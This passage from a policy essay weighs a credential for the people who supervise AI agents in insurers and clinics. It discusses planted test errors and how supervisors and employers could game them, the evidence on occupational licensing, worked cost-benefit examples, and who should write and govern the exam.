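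Supervisors may also start to assume that any strange case is a test. They should therefore treat every error as real, and the software should wait until they have responded before revealing that an error was planted. The deployer must keep planted cases out of the data the developer uses to train the agent, so that a planted error someone approved is not treated as an example of good work.

Supervisors and employers can both game the results. Supervisors may learn to recognise planted claims, as some airport officers recognise false threats. They might notice, for example, that the invented customers have no previous claims. They may also warn each other about that week's planted error. An employer that wants good figures can plant obvious errors and tell the regulator that its staff catch 98% of them. An outside body could make this harder by supplying some of the planted claims itself,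 based on errors that supervisors at several insurers have recently missed.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may reuse the data to judge people's general performance. A manager who wants to dismiss a supervisor could pick out that person's worst week. Supervisors who expect this have good reason to share tips about planted claims and to hide their real mistakes, which the employer needs to know about to correct.

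Employers should tell supervisors that they plant errors, but not when, and should let only a few people see individual results. After several poor months, a supervisor would get training and then take a full test, as airport officers do. The credentialing body would need only that test's result, and the employer could delete the daily scores once she passed.

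## What a credential would cost and whom it would exclude

Exams, monthly practice and planted claims take time that a supervisor could spend on real claims, and someone who fails may lose the job. Economists have measured similar costs in other occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that about one in five employed American adults holds a licence.

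### Why a licence can raise both quality and prices

The usual economic argument for licensing begins with buyers who can't judge what they are buying. If homeowners can't tell a trained electrician from an untrained one, they will pay both the same. Electricians then earn nothing extra by training, so too few do. Requiring a licence forces them all to train, and homeowners may gladly pay more for the better work.

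Requiring a credential keeps some people out of an occupation, and those who remain can charge more. Some customers would have been content with cheaper work, and others may now attempt jobs such as electrical wiring themselves. People already in the occupation often gain, particularly if the law exempts them from the new requirement. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* (Fisher and Schloss, 2016) describes how American eye doctors founded the first specialty board in 1917, when optometrists were competing for their patients and seeking licences of their own.

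This argument doesn't fully apply to AI agents, because the insurer that hires a supervisor can judge her work fairly well. The economic case for a credential therefore depends mainly on harm to claimants and other outsiders, which most studies of licensing don't measure.

### What happened in other occupations

Kleiner and Soltas compared the same occupations across American states with different licensing rules. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. After allowing for general differences between states and between occupations, they estimated that licensing raises wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but this offset only 80% of the increase in price. The workers' higher wages covered only 60% of what the required training cost them. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that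 workers and customers gained from dealing with each other.

These estimates assume that nobody else is affected. Kleiner and Soltas accept that danger to passers-by might justify licensing construction workers. Their results also come from occupations that only some states license. They expect licensing to do more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine. A three-hour test for claims supervisors would presumably keep out far fewer people than a licence that requires years of training.

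*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where people hire professionals for home improvements, and scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. A typical step up in strictness was from a pest controller in Oregon, who needs two exams, to a plumber in Rhode Island, who also needs five years' experience. That step was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or more repeat use of the site. The version published in 2024 reaches the same conclusions. On a similar website, Blair and Fisher (2022) found that licensing reduced by 25% the share of customer enquiries that professionals accepted, because fewer people were available to do the work.

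Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that customer ratings are a poor guide to hidden dangers. A homeowner may not find out for years that a roofer ignored basic safety measures, and their study could have missed rare but very serious mistakes. A credential for AI supervisors would be meant to prevent such mistakes.

The best evidence that licensing can prevent serious harm comes from American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states began to require a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that the laws reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%, or roughly 50 per 100,000 births at the rates of the time. The researchers checked whether better hygiene in general could explain the fall, but found no similar link between the laws and deaths from tetanus or from infections unrelated to childbirth.

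Hardly any law yet sets a minimum standard for people who supervise AI agents, as was true of midwives in 1900. Requiring a first credential may achieve more than tightening an existing one. But a midwife usually attended the birth alone, whereas a supervisor's results depend heavily on the agent and the employer. Licensing requirements for midwives also varied. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an exam, so the average effect of licensing does not show that exams saved lives.

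Licences can also exclude people who would do the job well. Farronato and colleagues cite research on Vietnamese manicurists who could not meet licensing requirements even though customers wanted their services. They also cite research suggesting that a licence can help minority workers prove their quality to customers. An insurer's best claims handler may have fifteen years' experience but no degree. A degree requirement would exclude her even if she could show her ability in a test on staged claims.

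### Medicine's bill

*A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) gives the most quoted estimate of what recertification costs, an average of $23,607 per doctor over ten years. That average covers all the board's doctors, including better-paid specialists such as cardiologists, though Fisher and Schloss attribute it to general internists. The average for general internists and hospitalists was $16,725.

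Fees made up only $2,349 of the $23,607. The rest was the doctors' time, which Sandhu and colleagues valued at their wages plus benefits. They assumed 14 hours of work in an ordinary year and 42 in an exam year, because nobody had measured the time precisely. They left out travel and revision courses, which can add several thousand dollars.

Richard Baron, who headed the board, disputed the estimate in comments to Reuters Health that The Rheumatologist published. He argued that most doctors would spend those hours keeping up with their field anyway. If that were true of half the hours, the average cost would fall to about $13,000. But the certificate's benefit would shrink too, because doctors would have done some of the learning without it.

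Baron also cited research that found savings for Medicare thirty times the costs. This was the study in which renewal did not reduce avoidable hospital admissions, though spending grew more slowly, by $167 per patient, for patients whose doctors had to renew. Sandhu and colleagues called this result a proof of concept, but warned against applying it to the 2015 programme, which had different requirements.

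Renewal has since become cheaper for many doctors. ABIM reports that 85% of those due for assessment in 2026 chose the quarterly questions over the ten-year exam. The questions take about four hours a year, according to Medical Economics' *New route to MOC is a hit with doctors* (2024), and ABIM's *MOC Fees* lists a fee of $220 a year for a first certificate. If a doctor's time is valued at the 2015 study's average hourly rate, the assessment alone costs roughly $850 a year in time and fees.

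### When a credential pays for itself

Sandhu and colleagues calculated that the 2015 programme would have to save $2,692 per doctor per year to cover its costs. A regulator can do a similar calculation for AI supervisors. A credential pays for itself if:

yearly cost per supervisor < (harmful actions reaching that supervisor per year) × (loss per action) × (rise in the share caught because of the credential)

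Suppose five seriously harmful actions reach a claims supervisor each year, each would cause a $10,000 loss, and the credential raises the share she catches by 5 percentage points. The credential is then worth up to 5 × $10,000 × 0.05 = $2,500 a year. If the exam costs $300 a year and she spends 30 hours a year on study and tests at $50 an hour, the total cost is $1,800 a year, so the credential is worth the expense.

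| Example | Harmful actions per year | Loss per action | Rise in share caught | Most the credential is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supervisor | 5 | $10,000 | 5 points | $2,500 |
| Claims supervisor, almost no effect | 5 | $10,000 | 0.1 points | $50 |
| Supervisor of an agent that could cause a disaster once in ten years | 0.1 | $5 million | 5 points | $25,000 |
| The same agent, almost no effect | 0.1 | $5 million | 0.1 points | $500 |

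Severe harm can justify an expensive credential even when the harm is very rare, but only if the credential increases the share of errors that supervisors catch. Nobody has measured that increase, and simply comparing certified and uncertified supervisors can greatly exaggerate it. In the earlier invented example, the course was worthless, yet certified supervisors caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than the others did. A regulator who put that difference into the formula would value the course at $6,000 a year.

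False alarms reduce the benefit, so the regulator should subtract:

(sound actions reviewed per year) × (rise in the share wrongly stopped) × (cost of each false alarm)

A supervisor who reviews 300 claims a day reviews about 60,000 a year. If the credential raises the share of sound claims she stops by 0.1 percentage points, that adds 60 false alarms a year. At $20 each in staff time and delay, they reduce the credential's value by $1,200, from $2,500 to $1,300, which is less than its $1,800 cost. A credential that made her better at telling good decisions from bad might instead reduce false alarms, which would add to its value.

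The loss should include what claimants suffer. If the insurer bears only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss, the credential is worth just $250 a year to the insurer, which won't voluntarily pay $1,800 for it. The credential is worth $2,500 a year to society, and that gap is the economic case for making it compulsory, although a regulator could also close the gap by making the insurer pay for the whole loss.

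Wages could add much more to the insurer's bill than the exam does. If certified supervisors became scarce enough to command the 15% wage premium that Kleiner and Soltas found, a supervisor earning $60,000 would cost another $9,000 a year. Some of that would be a transfer to the supervisor, so a regulator should not count all of it as a loss to society. The extra cost would still tempt the insurer to employ fewer supervisors and give each one more claims.

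A credential that pays for itself may still be a poor use of the money. The credential in the first example prevents one harmful action every four years on average. The same $1,800 would buy 36 hours of a second supervisor's time, enough to reread about 2,000 of the riskiest claims at a minute each. If the first supervisor misses one harmful action a year, the second would need to catch only a quarter of those misses to prevent as many.

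### Small organisations

A clinic with one supervised agent needs at least two credential holders to cover holidays and illness. It may also see few harmful actions. If only one harmful action reached its supervisors each year, with the same $10,000 loss and 5-point improvement, the credentials would be worth $500 in total and cost $3,600.

Exempting small clinics would leave their patients less protected than patients at a large hospital. Ten clinics could instead share two credentialed supervisors, and the credentials would then be worth $5,000 a year. The supervisors would have to learn how each clinic's agent works and have the authority to stop it.

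Leaving the test to employers might not be easier for small organisations. A large insurer can spread the cost of writing and updating hundreds of staged claims over 200 supervisors, but a clinic with two cannot. An outside body could build a shared bank of cases and let small employers add a few of their own.

### Who would write the exam

AI companies are already writing exams, though none is yet a legal requirement. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its programme to four certificates, which cover everyday use, building applications, and designing systems at two levels (*Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*). The exams are multiple choice, last two hours and cost $99 to $175. The certificates last a year, and holders can renew them with a free, unsupervised assessment. The total had reached 85,000 certifications by August 2026, according to CRN's *Anthropic Hits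 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, which quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that somebody had to set the standard and that the company intended to. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, OpenAI announced a plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, with both preparation and certification inside ChatGPT.

AI companies know their own models' weaknesses best, so an examiner needs their help. But they also gain when more people learn to use their products. A consulting firm needs 1,000 certified people, among other requirements, to reach the top tier of Anthropic's partner network. A demanding exam would make that number harder to reach, and Anthropic might prefer to leave out questions about when a customer should switch Claude off or choose a competitor's model. There is no evidence that Anthropic has made its exams easier for this reason. The incentive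 would matter much more if the law required people to pass them.

The rules could also favour large firms. Anthropic offers its certificates only to organisations in its partner network, which is free to join. Partners in the lowest tier pay full price, and those in higher tiers pay half. The exams are only in English. These terms are normal for a commercial programme, but they would be unfair in a licence that people needed for their jobs.

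An independent board has conflicts of interest too. According to Fisher and Schloss, who want to abolish time-limited certificates, the American Board of Internal Medicine received 98% of its revenue from testing fees. Its fee for renewing a certificate in general internal medicine rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014. A board that depends on fees has a reason to require more tests, and if its members were certified supervisors, they would also have a reason to keep newcomers out.

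In the safest arrangement for examining AI supervisors, AI companies would have to disclose their agents' known faults, deployers would supply recorded errors, and an independent body would write the exam cases and set the pass mark. That body's income should not depend on how many people take the exam or how often, and insurers' customers or patients' representatives should sit on its board. It should also publish how often people fail and whether those who pass prevent more harm.

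### Keeping ordinary users out of it

A licence for everyone who uses an AI agent would be impossible to enforce, and absurd, because it would cover people who let an agent book their holidays. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that licensing AI developers would exclude competitors and enrich established companies, while free models would escape it much as pirate radio stations escape broadcasting licences. A credential for supervisors would be easier to enforce if it applied only inside organisations that regulators already inspect, such as hospitals and insurers.

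The requirement should therefore apply only when an organisation uses an agent to make decisions about other people in a high-stakes setting. Within that organisation, it should cover whoever is primarily responsible for the agent's limits and whoever gives final approval to its serious actions. FINRA's rule for trading algorithms has a similar scope.

By this standard, a patient who uses an agent to appeal a refused claim would not need a credential, nor would a claims handler who has an agent draft a letter. The manager who lets the insurer's agent refuse to cover hospital treatment would need one, as would the supervisor who approves the refusals.

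A money threshold could exempt small matters from the credential requirement, much as California lets painters do small jobs without a licence. But a threshold applied to each payment would give deployers a reason to split large decisions into small ones. Since small harms can add up, the threshold should apply to the total harm the agent could do before somebody stops it.
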